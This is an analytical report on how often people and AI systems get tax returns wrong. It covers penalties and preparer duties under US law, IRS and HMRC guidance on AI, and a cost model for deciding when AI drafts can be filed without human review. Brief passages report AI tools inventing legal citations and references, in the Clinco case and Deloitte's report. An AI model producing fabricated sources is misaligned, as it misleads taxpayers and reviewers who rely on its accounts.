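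TIGTA warned in *Ensuring the Quality Review Process Is Consistently Followed Remains a Problem for the Volunteer Program* (2012) that these reviews might not be reliable. But when it rechecked 44 of the 298 returns reviewed in 2015, it agreed that volunteers had prepared most of them accurately. The 96% is probably a fair estimate of how well volunteers handle the facts they have, but the undercover visits are better evidence of how often they miss a fact.

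Undercover tests can also give misleading results. The volunteers' score rose from 59% in 2009 to 90% in 2010. According to Accounting Today's *Accuracy Rates Declining at Volunteer Tax Prep Sites*, the auditors suspected that volunteers had learned to recognise the test cases. After the auditors wrote new cases, the score fell to 39%.

### Tax authority staff

If tax authority staff answer 46% of test questions wrongly, it doesn't follow that they would get 46% of returns wrong, because answering a question is a different task from preparing a return. The person asking has already identified the issue, and the answer usually depends on one rule. A preparer has to notice the issue unprompted and get the rest of the return right too.

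That 46% comes from TIGTA's *Limited Testing Showed That Taxpayer Assistance Centers Did Not Always Provide Accurate Guidance* (June 2026). TIGTA staff made 91 unannounced visits to 82 IRS walk-in centres between February and May 2025. They received full assistance on 61 visits, and a wrong answer on 28 of those. On 19 of the other 30 visits, employees gave a brief reply that was incomplete or inaccurate. A guard refused entry on 9, and the centre was unexpectedly closed on 2.

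*TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers* (Bramwell, 2026) gives 33% as the figure for the 19 brief replies, but 33% is the share for all 30 visits without full assistance. The brief replies were 21% of visits. If they count as failures, staff failed on 47 of the 80 visits where they gave any answer, or 59%.

The rate depends heavily on which questions are asked. Twenty of the 28 wrong answers were to a single question, whether someone can recover their share of a joint refund when the IRS would otherwise put it towards a spouse's old tax debt. IRS employees are supposed to answer such questions using a program that guides them through the relevant facts, but TIGTA saw that they did not always use it.

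Canadian results were worse. For the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), auditors made 167 calls between February and May 2025 and asked general questions. Staff accurately answered 17% of the questions on individual tax, 56% on benefits and 54% on business tax. But in a sample of recorded calls from real taxpayers, 93% of answers about an individual's own tax account were accurate. Those calls included requests such as help with an error code or a copy of a document, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

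The auditors also asked publicly available AI tools six questions, and the tools got five right. Six questions are too few to show whether people or software are more accurate.

| Group | Date and sample | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preparers (GAO) | Random audits, tax years 2006–2009 | No change to tax or refund | 50% |
| Paid preparers (GAO) | Random audits, tax years 2006–2009 | No change to tax or refund | 40% |
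| Chain preparers (GAO) | 19 undercover visits, 2014 | Correct refund | 11% |
| Volunteers (TIGTA) | 39 undercover visits, 2013 | Correct return | 51% |
| Volunteers (IRS) | 133 real returns, 2025 | Return passed quality review | 96% |
| IRS walk-in staff (TIGTA) | 61 visits with full assistance, 2025 | Correct answer to a question | 54% |
| Canadian call centre staff (Office of the Auditor General of Canada) | Individual tax questions, from 167 calls, 2025 | Correct answer to a question | 17% |

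### The argument from human error

With human error rates this high, it is tempting to conclude that AI may file unaided once it errs no more often than the human it replaces. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Society accepts the errors in the returns that people file now.
2. The AI system gets no more of the same returns wrong than the person it replaces.
3. An AI error costs as much, on average, as a human one.
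4. Errors add up in the same way whoever makes them.

If all four are true, replacing the person makes nothing worse, and it saves time and fees.

It is doubtful that society approves of the current error rate rather than just tolerating it. The IRS tried to require testing and continuing education for paid preparers, but courts ruled in 2013 and 2014 that it lacked the authority. The argument would still work with a weaker premise, that a change is permissible if it leaves nobody worse off than now. The other three premises are bigger problems for the argument.

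### Which human the AI replaces

The error rates in the table are not directly comparable, because each group had different returns and a different test. An AI system that got 30% of returns wrong would have a lower error rate than the average self-preparer and a much higher one than a volunteer under quality review. But some of the errors behind the 50% and 60% figures come from taxpayers who hid or forgot income, and an AI system would file those returns wrong too. TaxLab's simulated taxpayer answers every question correctly, so TaxLab scores can't be compared with audit results.

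A fair test would have people and software prepare returns for the same taxpayers. Undercover visits already come close to TaxLab's design. An auditor could present the waitress's case to 20 offices and 20 AI products, and score all 40 returns against one answer key.

Even a fair test could make the wrong comparison, because the alternative to letting AI file without review is often the same AI with a human reviewer. If 20% of the AI's drafts are wrong and the reviewer catches half of them, 10% of the filed returns are wrong. Dropping the review doubles that to 20%. That is still far better than a person who gets 50% wrong, but taxpayers are worse off than they were with the reviewer, before counting what the review cost.

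Comparing the AI with a person working alone makes more sense for someone who would never have had a real reviewer. If our receptionist would otherwise fill in the forms herself, and would approve any draft that showed a refund, she is better off with an AI system that makes fewer mistakes than she does.

### Whether equal frequency means equal cost

The undercover visits show that an error rate is a poor measure of how large the errors are in dollars. Chain preparers got 17 of 19 refunds wrong, and volunteers got 19 of 39 returns wrong, so the chains' error rate was a little under twice as high. But the chains missed the correct amount by about $1,400 per return, roughly nine times the volunteers' average of about $150.

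Sixteen of the volunteers' 19 errors would have cost taxpayers a total of $4,677. Nearly all of the chain preparers' errors cost the Treasury money instead, at least until an audit. Replacing one kind of preparer with the other would therefore shift losses between the public and low-income families, even if the error rate stayed the same.

An AI system could match the human error rate and still do more harm, for example if it made fewer small mistakes but sometimes invented a large deduction. It could also do less harm if it reported side income that human preparers left out. To test whether matching the human error rate is enough, one would have to compare the dollar amounts by which AI and human preparers overstate and understate tax.

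It also matters whether anyone compensates the taxpayer for an error. In an article from CJME, a Canadian broadcaster, a tax lawyer said that people who file incorrectly after bad advice from the revenue agency's call centre have no legal recourse. A software guarantee that covers the error may leave a customer better off than someone who relied on bad advice from the agency.

### One mistake on many returns

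Paid preparers completed about 81 million returns for 2011, and about 676,000 preparers had registered with the IRS by March 2014, which works out to roughly 120 returns each. If 3% of a preparer's clients have equipment used partly for business and she misreads the rule on it, she gets about four returns wrong. The same mistake in an AI product with a million users would affect about 30,000 returns, probably all in the same direction.

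The average number of errors can be the same in both cases. What changes is how far a bad year can depart from the average. Let *N* be the number of returns, *p* the probability that each is wrong, and *ρ* the correlation between errors on any two returns, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always occur together. The standard deviation of the number of wrong returns, a measure of its typical distance from the average, is

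√(*N* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*])

With a million returns and an error rate of 1%, an average of 10,000 will be wrong. If errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 100, so the total hardly varies. If the correlation between errors is only 0.001, the standard deviation rises to about 3,150. A correlation that small would be very hard to notice in a test of 50 returns.

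Human errors aren't independent either. Four of the preparers that GAO visited overstated the waitress's refund by exactly $654 because they left out her tips. Three more were wrong by exactly $3,718 because they also claimed the child who did not live with her. People share misconceptions and incentives, and most already use one of about a dozen tax engines, where a single bug can affect many returns. AI errors also vary from run to run, so a model will not get every similar return wrong. The difference is one of degree, but it could be large if most taxpayers end up using products built on a few models.

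Defenders of AI filing without human review reasonably reply that an error an AI repeats across many returns can be found once and corrected for everyone. That isn't possible with 676,000 preparers, because each has to learn the rule separately. TIGTA reported inaccurate returns prepared by volunteers year after year, and in 2013 it was still recommending more training.

The reply works only if someone finds the error, and users may not notice it. People whose refunds are too large seldom complain. An independent check of a random sample would help. If a mistake affects 3% of returns, a sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected return. If it affects one return in 1,000, the sample must be about 3,000 to have the same chance. The checker also has to recognise the mistake.

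Then the company has to work out whose returns are wrong, which requires a record of which version of the system prepared each return and what facts it used. The company can recalculate a return if the model applied the wrong rule to the right facts, but if the system never collected a fact it needed, such as how many nights a child spent at home, someone has to contact every parent who might be affected.

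Timing also limits the benefit. The IRS had received 140.6 million individual returns by 18 April 2025, so a software correction in May would come too late for most people. They would need amended returns, and someone would have to prepare these and get the taxpayers to approve them. That may not happen even after someone finds an error. Canada Revenue Agency staff reviewed recorded calls, but the Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that when they identified a wrong answer, the agency did nothing to correct it for the caller.

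A shared error is therefore easier to repair than thousands of separate ones, provided the company keeps the records, pays for the sampling and is required to correct past returns. Otherwise, the shared error may just affect more returns without being easier to repair.

### As good as a person, or below a fixed limit

The argument from human error uses a relative standard, in which the error rate permitted for AI depends on how often people get returns wrong. An absolute standard sets a fixed limit, such as errors in 2% of returns, regardless of the human rate.

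A relative standard never forbids an improvement. Suppose people who prepare their own returns get half of them wrong and an AI system gets 10% wrong. A 2% ceiling on the error rate would require a person to review every return the AI drafts. Those who could afford a competent reviewer would benefit, but others might go back to doing their own returns, which would be wrong five times as often as the AI's.

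The human error rate may be a poor target for AI. Matching paid preparers' 60% error rate would allow a system that gets most returns wrong. The target would also differ between Oregon and other states, and it would shift as people came to rely on AI. If they lost the habit of preparing their own returns, the human error rate could rise, and the standard would become easier to meet without any improvement in the software.

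An absolute ceiling avoids these problems, but someone has to justify the number, which depends on what errors and reviews cost. A ceiling on the overall error rate also gives little protection against shared mistakes. A system that misreads one rule affecting 1% of returns could stay under the 2% limit, yet file 10,000 returns with the same error if it had a million users. Limiting that risk requires a separate ceiling on how many returns or how much money a single mistake can affect before someone has to find it.

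## What the law and tax authorities require now

A government can regulate the accuracy of tax returns in three ways. It can impose a duty of care on a person and penalize carelessness, but not every honest mistake. It can require a product to pass a test before anyone may file with it. Or it can set a maximum error rate and act against any system that exceeds it, however careful its developers were.

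US tax law relies mainly on duties of care. The IRS also tests software before accepting electronic returns from it, but the tests cover only a small part of what an AI system does. The IRS and HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, both issued guidance on AI in 2026, but neither included a maximum error rate. The same rules therefore apply to a system that gets 1% of drafts wrong and one that gets 30% wrong.

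### The taxpayer's duty and the 20% penalty

When the receptionist signs Form 1040, she declares under penalties of perjury that she has examined the return and believes it is correct. If she files an AI system's draft without looking at it, her statement that she examined it is false.

An honest mistake is more likely to lead to a civil penalty than to a prosecution. The accuracy-related penalty is 20% of the underpaid tax. It can apply to negligence or to a substantial understatement, which means the return understates the tax by more than $5,000 or 10% of the correct tax, whichever is greater. In *Olsen v. Comm'r* (U.S. Tax Court, 2011), for example, the IRS determined that a patent attorney owed another $9,297 in tax and a $1,859 penalty.

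If the receptionist's correct tax is $2,792, the $5,000 threshold applies. For someone whose correct tax is $80,000, the threshold is $8,000. An ordinary mistake on the receptionist's return will fall well short of $5,000, but she could still owe the negligence penalty, which has no minimum amount.

These thresholds depend on the size of the error on each return, regardless of how many returns have the same error. An AI product could understate the tax of a million customers by $400 each, or $400 million in total, without causing any substantial understatements. Businesses face a separate penalty for incorrect information returns, such as 1099s, which does increase with the number of errors. It can be $250 per mistake, up to $3 million, according to Gray Reed's *Tax Court Ruling Could Impact AI Software Tax Reporting* (2025). A business whose software made one mistake on each of 12,000 forms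 would reach that limit.

A taxpayer can avoid the 20% penalty by showing that she had reasonable cause for the error and acted in good faith. The IRS first has to produce evidence that the penalty applies, and then she has to prove her defence. Courts decide case by case, and under Treasury regulations the most important factor is generally how much effort she made to work out the right tax.

Wood (2026), in *IRS Waives Penalties For Reasonable Cause—Not For AI Tax Research*, writes that the reasonable-cause defence depends on what the taxpayer did, not on how much legal authority she can cite. He imagines someone who earned $300,000 and copied a lower figure from a faulty 1099. The mistake is easy to excuse if the form showed $285,000, but much harder if it showed $300. An AI system that extracts figures accurately might enter either amount, but the person who earned the money would notice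 the $300 at once if she looked.

### When taxpayers blame their software

Most taxpayers who blame their software in court lose. *You're Only as Good as Your Tax Software* (Marr, 2013) traces the argument's popularity to Timothy Geithner, who became Treasury Secretary in 2009. Geithner had failed to pay $42,702 in social security and self-employment taxes while working for the International Monetary Fund, and he implied at his confirmation hearing that TurboTax was to blame. The IRS waived his penalties, and according to a tax lawyer's blog, it did so partly because of TurboTax.

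Other taxpayers soon tried the same defence. One, Lam, had combined losses from her real estate business with unrelated losses, and cited a Wikipedia article about Geithner in her defence. The Tax Court found no flaw in the software and upheld the penalty. Another taxpayer, Parker, had a case even closer to Geithner's, since he too had worked for the Fund, used TurboTax and left out self-employment tax. The court told him he had to establish his defence on the facts of his own case, and he lost.

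In a 2000 case, Bunney, the Tax Court remarked that tax software can be no better than the information people enter. It quoted that remark in 2017 when it upheld penalties against a taxpayer named Bulakites, according to The Tax Adviser's *Taxpayer Cannot Blame Software*. (The similarly named Bulas case of 2011 was about an accountant who wanted to deduct his hallway and bathroom as office space. Erb (2011), in *Tax Court Rules Bathroom Deduction All Wet*, mentions no software defence.)

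In *Morales v. Comm'r* (2012), a U.S. Tax Court judge thought TurboTax was unlikely to produce a result contrary to the tax code if users followed its instructions. That assumption is fair for conventional tax software but much weaker for a language model, which can receive the right facts and still apply last year's rule.

Olsen, the patent attorney, was the first taxpayer to win with this defence, according to Marr. His wife had received interest from a trust, along with a Schedule K-1, a form neither of them had seen before. He bought a more advanced version of his software to handle it. He entered the trust's name and tax number correctly but made a typing slip in the rest, which kept the interest off the return. He reviewed the return and ran the program's checks, but neither caught the mistake. The judge excused him because the slip was isolated and he had made a real effort to get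 the return right.

In the Busch case, a couple entered mortgage interest of $21,201.25, but their software recorded it as $2,120,125, according to Procedurally Taxing's *Honest Mistakes Happen*. Anyone who opened the return could have seen the error. The judge accepted that people make honest mistakes and that not every one deserves a penalty. But the couple's defence failed because they had not reviewed the return properly, according to Tax Notes' *Failure to Review Return Undermines Couple’s Penalty Defense*.

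The same duty applies when a human drafts the return. The Tax Adviser (2011) describes the case of Woodsum, a taxpayer whose preparer left out some income. The Tax Court held that a reasonable review would have revealed the omission, and that taxpayers cannot avoid their duty to file accurately by shifting responsibility to a preparer.

Olsen's review caught nothing, but he avoided the penalty because he had tried. The defence therefore gives taxpayers a reason to review their returns, though not necessarily to review them well. Someone who files without a review would have to show effort in another way, perhaps by choosing a well-tested product and answering its questions carefully. Olsen's upgrade counted in his favour, but he had also reviewed his return.

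Olsen's win is also a weak basis for future cases because the judge decided it under a procedure for small disputes, and such opinions do not set a precedent. Marr argues that the court should have imposed the penalty, partly because the software had worked properly and the mistake was Olsen's own. The court forgave a careful man's typing error without ruling that people may rely on software.

A newer case more closely resembles an AI error. Jiaxing Huang used TurboTax for 2015 and 2016, when her parents, who lived abroad, gave her money to move to the United States and buy a house. According to the program, users did not have to report cash gifts they received, but she should have reported her foreign gifts on Form 3520. She filed the forms promptly after finding out in 2018, and the IRS charged her late-filing penalties that at one point exceeded $153,000. It later reduced them to $36,495,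 which she paid and then sued to recover.

In 2025 a federal district court in California, citing Olsen, let Huang's reasonable-cause claim go ahead, according to Parker Tax Publishing's *Reasonable Cause Defense Based on Bad TurboTax Advice Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The IRS had objected that she never claimed to have entered complete and accurate information, that she had not consulted a professional, and that the same court had rejected a TurboTax defence in 2018. The judge replied that the 2018 ruling came at a later stage of that case. The decision establishes only that Huang's account, if true, could amount to reasonable cause. It also concerned a late-filing penalty, so it is at best a hint of how a court would apply the 20% penalty to someone whose AI agent misstated the law.

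Wood is more pessimistic. He writes that the Taxpayer Advocate Service thinks relying on AI advice is unlikely to be reasonable if no professional has vetted it. But the article he links to, the Service's *Is AI Generated Tax Advice Making the Grade?* (2024), does not discuss penalties. It advises people not to rely solely on AI and reminds them that they are responsible for what they file. Wood's prediction may still be correct, since the Tax Court has generally expected people to check.

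### What a preparer answers for

Under section 6694 of the Internal Revenue Code, a paid preparer can owe a penalty if a client's return shows too little tax because of a position without enough legal support. The penalty is the greater of $1,000 or half the preparer's fee for that return. If the preparer was reckless or understated the tax on purpose, it rises to the greater of $5,000 or three-quarters of the fee.

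How much support is enough depends on what the return discloses. The University of Illinois Tax School's *Rulings and Cases* (2011) distinguishes two main grades:

- **Substantial authority** means that the statutes, rulings and cases in favour of a position carry substantial weight compared with those against it. Neither the taxpayer nor the preparer owes a penalty for such a position, even if the IRS successfully challenges it.
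- **Reasonable basis** is a lower grade. It protects them only if the return adequately discloses the position.

Tax shelters have to meet a stricter test, which is that the position would more likely than not succeed.

These grades suit disagreements about the law. They are little help with the receptionist's camera, where the rule is clear and the hard part is establishing how much she used it for weddings. They are even less help when an AI agent misreads a W-2, because that error involves no legal position.

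These requirements also assume that the legal authorities cited for a position exist. Journal of Accountancy's *A recipe for sanctions* discusses Clinco, a 2026 Tax Court case about citations that AI had invented. The citations were in a legal brief, not a tax return, but a preparer who accepts an AI agent's citation without opening the source could have to defend a position with no legal authority to support it.

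### Whom Circular 230 covers

Treasury Department Circular 230 sets the rules of conduct for people who practise before the IRS. Anyone who breaks them risks censure, suspension, disbarment from practice or a fine. The rules cover attorneys, certified public accountants, enrolled agents (tax specialists licensed by the IRS) and two kinds of retirement-plan specialist, according to the IRS Office of Professional Responsibility's *Drawing the Line* (2026).

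Preparing returns for pay does not by itself count as practice before the IRS. A federal appeals court decided this in Loving v. IRS, one of the rulings that stopped the IRS from testing paid preparers. The court reasoned that a preparer is not the taxpayer's agent because she has no authority to bind the taxpayer. Preparers without a professional credential come under the main conduct rules only if they join a voluntary IRS programme, which lets them represent clients in audits of returns they prepared and signed.

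Circular 230's diligence rule explicitly covers preparing and filing returns, so a CPA has to follow it even for a simple 1040. An uncredentialed preparer could use the same AI agent as the CPA and have no duties under the circular, and neither does someone who prepares their own return. The circular doesn't list software companies as practitioners either, although they decide how an AI agent behaves.

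### Alert 2026-19

On 24 June 2026 the Office of Professional Responsibility, which enforces Circular 230, issued Alert 2026-19, which applies existing rules to the use of AI in tax practice and adds no new ones. The most detailed account of the alert is Current Federal Tax Developments' *Professional Responsibility in the Age of Generative AI*, which its publisher prepared with help from NotebookLM, an AI tool. It agrees with Accounting Today's *IRS rolls out introductory AI guidelines for tax practitioners* on competence and firm procedures.

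Diligence requires practitioners to thoroughly review everything that AI creates, and to verify its facts, citations and calculations, before it goes to a client or the IRS. This effectively bars anyone the circular covers from letting AI file returns without human review. But the office did not define a thorough review, and it set no minimum time or minimum share of errors that a review must catch. Whether a CPA who signs off a "zero-touch" return in a few minutes has met the standard depends on how complicated the return was and what she looked at.

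To be competent, practitioners must understand the technology as well as the law, including how an AI system produces its output and where it tends to go wrong. They must also judge whether the output is suitable for IRS matters. To do that, a practitioner would want to know how often the system's drafts are wrong, but TaxGPT and Instead gave no error rates when they announced their products. A firm could estimate the rate by recording every correction its reviewers make, although the record would omit errors they missed.

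**Firm procedures.** The people in charge of a firm's tax practice must take reasonable steps to ensure that it has adequate procedures. For AI, these include training staff, handling data securely, monitoring accuracy and vetting outside tools. They can face discipline if they fail to take those steps through wilfulness, recklessness or gross incompetence, or if they know, or should know, about a pattern of violations and do not act promptly. A single wrong return would therefore seldom be enough for discipline, but an error that an AI agent repeats on 40 clients' returns looks much more like a pattern.

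Practitioners who give written tax advice must verify AI projections or statements before relying on them. If they cannot tell how a system reached its answer, relying on it may be unreasonable. The office treats an AI draft of such advice as a starting point for the practitioner's own work. When giving this advice, practitioners also must not consider the chance that the IRS won't audit the return.

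Practitioners who bill for hours that AI saved them may break the rule against unconscionable fees, and the office wants firms to pass the savings on to clients. Practitioners must also keep client data out of unsecured or public AI systems, because unauthorised disclosure can lead to civil and criminal penalties under the tax code.

Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners* quotes the office as saying that final decisions "must always rest with qualified professionals". The word "always" leaves no room for a lower standard of review as the software improves. In the passages the trade press quotes, the office bases the duty to review on the practitioner's role, regardless of how accurate the system is.

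The professional bodies have mostly endorsed this reading. The AICPA, the main US accountants' association, tells members in its *Introductory guidelines for responsible AI use in federal tax practice* (2026) that they may use AI if they keep human oversight and accountability. In July 2024, the American Bar Association issued a similar ethics opinion on lawyers' use of generative AI.

### What a product has to pass

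Before the IRS accepts electronic returns from a software product, the developer has to pass the IRS's Assurance Testing System. The IRS publishes a set of invented taxpayers, and the developer uses the product to prepare and transmit their returns. The IRS then checks that the returns arrive in the right format and satisfy its validation rules, such as that required entries are present and related figures agree. Developers repeat the test every year. When Instead announced that it had completed government testing, it was presumably referring to tests of this kind.

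Passing the test shows that a product can prepare and send an acceptable return when someone supplies the facts. It is weak evidence of an AI agent's accuracy, because the agent's main task is to find and sort those facts. If the agent wrongly lists a taxpayer as head of household, the figures on her return can still agree with one another, and the return can pass validation. Developers also see the test cases in advance, and because the test takes place before the filing season, a company could replace its language model after passing, during the season.

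HMRC's written rules go further. Developers whose products connect through its Developer Hub must comply with the hub's Terms of Use, and HMRC can suspend or remove their access if they don't. Taxpayers and their advisers submitted about 90% of returns through commercial software in 2024 to 2025, so the quality of that software matters a great deal to HMRC.

In its January 2026 guidance, *Guidelines for using generative artificial intelligence if you’re a software developer*, HMRC expects AI to support human judgement, not replace it. It also expects products to flag complicated cases and remind users that they are responsible for the accuracy of their returns. HMRC does not approve or endorse any product, so no developer can claim that an AI tool has met its standard.

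HMRC (2026) published a plan for stricter software standards that explicitly introduces no new enforceable requirements. It aims to work with the industry on detailed standards until autumn 2026, run trials with software providers until early 2027, and make final decisions in mid to late 2027. The table compares the areas that HMRC lists for its Terms of Use with the two newer documents.

| Subject | Binding: Terms of Use | Expected: January 2026 guidelines | Planned: March 2026 |
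|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tax | Not a listed area | Results comply with legislation and case law | "Demonstrably accurate" calculations, tested before release |
| Human checking | Not a listed area | Prompts to check where needed, and a way to correct errors | Prompts and warnings as users enter data |
| Records | Data handling | Users can identify the source data | Audit trail of user actions and system events |
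| Errors after release | Service management | Users can report problems | Prompt repair, and reports of significant problems to HMRC |
| Security | Required | Required by data protection law, plus good practice | Existing requirements continue |

Neither document gives an error rate. In its guidelines, HMRC expects developers to make sure that all software outputs fully comply with the law. Read literally, that allows no errors, which no developer could promise, so it is better read as an aim than as a limit. "Demonstrably accurate" could become a real product test, but HMRC applies the phrase to software that performs calculations and acknowledges that accuracy also depends on what users enter. A test of calculations alone would miss errors in what is entered, as the IRS's test does.

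The plans for handling errors after release are more promising because they could require the records and prompt repairs needed to correct a mistake shared across returns. Alert 2026-19 places its duties on individual practitioners, who see only their own clients' returns.

### Who pays when the software is wrong

The taxpayer owes the correct tax in every case. If an AI agent leaves out income and the IRS finds it later, she must pay the missing tax and interest, and possibly a penalty. A guarantee from the vendor may reimburse some of this, but it does not change what she owes the government.

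If a couple's correct tax is $20,000 and their AI-drafted return shows $14,000, they have understated their tax by $6,000. That exceeds the $5,000 threshold, so they owe a 20% penalty of $1,200 unless they can show reasonable cause. With the penalty, they owe $7,200 plus interest. A preparer who signed the return might also owe a penalty, but only if the error came from a position without enough legal support. The Tax Adviser warns that clients will probably expect a preparer to reimburse them for a penalty caused by her error, regardless of how a court judges the clients' own review of the return.

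Intuit offers to cover penalties and interest caused by a calculation error, so the couple could recover the $1,200 and the interest if the engine had miscalculated. But the offer would have been little use in most of the cases that reached court. Olsen mistyped an entry, and Lam combined the wrong losses. Huang received bad advice on whether to file a form, which involved no calculation. The Busches would have had the best argument, because their software misread a correct figure.

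To be worth much, a guarantee for an AI agent would have to cover wrong facts and wrong categories, because the agent takes over those parts of the job. A customer comparing guarantees, such as Magnetic's accuracy guarantee for its agent, should check how the vendor's current terms define an error, what the maximum payment is, and whether she must review the draft first. A review requirement would be reasonable for a product that someone is supposed to check, but it would make the guarantee useless for filing without human review.

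Vendors sometimes compensate customers for errors even without a guarantee. In 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a government report that contained AI-generated quotes and references to reports that did not exist. The receptionist, whose fee is perhaps $100, has far less bargaining power than a government.

All these rules also don't cover errors that make taxpayers overpay. If the draft had shown $26,000, the couple would have overpaid by $6,000, and there would be no penalty for anyone to reimburse. A vendor that cared only about penalties could minimise them by making its system too cautious about deductions, although competition over refunds discourages this.

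### Whether the IRS should write rules for AI

One argument for specific standards is that taxpayers cannot tell in advance what counts as reasonable reliance. Mock and Shurtz argue in *The TurboTax Defense* that the courts missed a chance to clarify this for ordinary software, and that the Treasury should issue detailed guidelines or regulations on when reliance excuses a taxpayer. Similar rules for AI could, for example, protect a taxpayer who answered every question truthfully and confirmed a short list of facts that software often gets wrong. Taxpayers and vendors would then both know which questions the software should ask and which facts to check.

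Circular 230 does not cover uncredentialed preparers or vendors, and a duty that falls on individuals is a poor way to detect the same mistake repeated on 30,000 returns. Each taxpayer might have a good excuse, and then nobody would owe a penalty even though the Treasury had lost the money.

One argument for relying on existing duties is that AI is changing quickly. *OPR Guidance on Use of AI in Tax Practice* (Stromsem, 2026) describes Alert 2026-19 as broad and general, partly because generative AI is still evolving. That is a sensible reason for the IRS to avoid naming particular techniques. A rule based on the models of 2025, which got most TaxCalcBench returns wrong, might have required checks that no longer make sense for a system that writes and debugs its own tax program, while the duty of diligence would not have needed rewriting. *IRS Sets Introductory Guidelines on AI Use for Tax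 Professionals* (Bramwell, 2026) quotes the IRS Office of Professional Responsibility as saying that the obligations of competence, diligence and confidentiality "remain unchanged".

After Loving, the IRS would probably need Congress to act before it could impose AI rules on every paid preparer. Starting with software would be more practical, because the IRS already decides which products may file electronically. It could add test cases that require the product to ask for missing facts, and keep those cases secret until the test. A maximum error rate would be harder to introduce, since the IRS would first have to produce a reliable answer key and a representative sample of returns.

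Existing duties are adequate while a person reviews each draft, because a court or the IRS can ask what that person did. They work much less well when AI files without human review, because the taxpayer would only have answered some questions and pressed a button, leaving little conduct to judge. The vendor could best prevent an error, yet it has no duty under Circular 230 and does not owe the taxpayer's 20% penalty. Before the IRS could accept returns filed this way, it would need another way to hold the vendor accountable, such as a test of complete returns or a limit on how many may be wrong.

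## What error rate would justify filing without review

A limit on wrong returns needs a number, and one way to find it is to compare the cost of a review with the losses the review prevents. Let *c* be the cost of reviewing one draft, whether that is a professional's fee or the taxpayer's own time. Let *L* be the average cost of an error that gets through. With a draft error rate of *p* and a catch rate of *d*, the review prevents an expected loss of *p* × *d* × *L*, so it pays when

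*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Dividing both sides by *d* × *L* gives the review threshold, the draft error rate below which a review costs more than the losses it prevents:

review threshold = *c* / (*d* × *L*)

In a hypothetical case, a review costs $60 and catches 70% of wrong drafts, and an uncaught error costs $800. Filing without review is then cheaper if the error rate is below 60 / (0.7 × 800), or about 10.7%. If 8 drafts in 100 are wrong, reviewing all 100 costs $6,000 and prevents $4,480 of losses. If 15 are wrong, the same $6,000 prevents $8,400.

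The formula can also give the average error cost at which review breaks even, given an error rate. TaxLab's results put the draft error rate of Claude Opus 5.5 between 18% and 36%. At 18%, a $60 review with the same catch rate pays for itself if the average error costs more than $476. At 36%, the threshold is $238. TaxLab's cases are harder than most people's returns, so the break-even cost for an ordinary filer would probably be higher.

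*L* and *p* must cover the same errors. When GPT-6 calculated returns with web search, Han and colleagues marked 34% of them wrong under the strict rule and 22% under the lenient one. Multiplying the 34% by the average cost of errors larger than a few dollars would overstate the expected loss by about half, because the 34% also includes smaller errors.

### Imperfect and expensive reviewers

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves a more general version of the rule for single entries on financial documents. Review has the lower expected cost when

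*q* < 1 − *r* − *c* / *L*

where *q* is the probability that the entry is already right and *r* is the probability that it is still wrong after review. If *r* is *p* × (1 − *d*), this is the same rule as before. But *r* can also include mistakes that the reviewer introduces. If she spoils one correct draft in 100, the threshold in the example rises from 10.7% to 12.0%.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses the simplest form of the rule, which assumes that review prevents the whole loss. The threshold is then *c* / *L*, or 7.5% in the example. A 70% catch rate raises it to 10.7%, and a 35% catch rate raises it to 21.4%. Worse reviewers therefore make it easier to justify filing without review, and a firm could get its AI system under the threshold by letting its reviewers become careless. If the threshold is high because the catch rate is low, the firm should find out what a better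 review would cost before it drops the one it has.

Review also costs more in April than in June, because other clients are waiting. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this by adding the cost of delaying other clients to each minute of review. In the model, longer reviews catch more errors, but each extra minute helps less than the last. If half an hour costs $60 and catches 70% of errors, ten minutes on the same curve costs $20 and catches 33%. The ten-minute review breaks even at an error rate of 7.6% and the half-hour review at 10.7%, so between those rates only the shorter review is worth doing. If the April backlog doubles the cost of a minute, both thresholds double.

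### Why the threshold differs between returns

The next table varies the example. The figures are again invented, except for the $170 loss on a wage return, which is close to the median extra tax the Government Accountability Office found on self-prepared returns with errors.

| Return and review | Cost of review | Catch rate | Average loss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $60 | 70% | $800 | 10.7% |
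| One W-2, same review | $60 | 70% | $170 | 50% |
| One W-2, quick check | $10 | 70% | $170 | 8.4% |
| Small business, same review | $60 | 70% | $6,000 | 1.4% |
| Small business, full review | $300 | 70% | $6,000 | 7.1% |

If both returns get the same $60 review, the wage earner's error-rate threshold is 35 times the business owner's. Most of that difference disappears when the review is matched to the return, because a W-2 takes a few minutes to check against a draft and a business's accounts take hours. The wage earner is still the better candidate for filing without review, because a return with one W-2 has fewer chances for error, so its error rate is more likely to fall below whatever threshold applies.

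An average error rate can hide this kind of variation. Suppose 8% of a firm's drafts are wrong, which is below the 10.7% threshold, so reviewing every draft would lose the firm's clients about $15 per return. If a fifth of the drafts are wrong 30% of the time and the rest 2.5% of the time, reviewing only the risky fifth would gain clients an average of $108 per return reviewed. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a study of when an AI system should hand a case to a person, proves that when reviews are limited, total cost is lowest if they go to the cases with the largest expected savings.

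*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that review priority should depend on whether the reviewer can fix the error, as well as on how likely the draft is to be wrong. A reviewer who sees only documents cannot catch the receptionist's unrecorded cash, so review would not be worth paying for to catch that error, however high the draft error rate.

### The taxpayer's threshold and the tax authority's

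The formula has a single loss term, *L*, but the taxpayer and the tax authority lose different things when a return is wrong. The taxpayer loses any tax she overpays, any penalties and interest if the IRS catches an underpayment, and some peace of mind.

In *Subjective Costs of Tax Compliance*, Choi and Jurow Kleiman (2024) asked taxpayers to choose between hypothetical tax services at various prices. On average, people would pay about $72 to remove the risk of a mistake or an audit, and about $53 to remove all the time they spend on their taxes. The $53 works out to roughly $6.40 an hour, well below most people's wages, and respondents put almost no value on saving a single hour.

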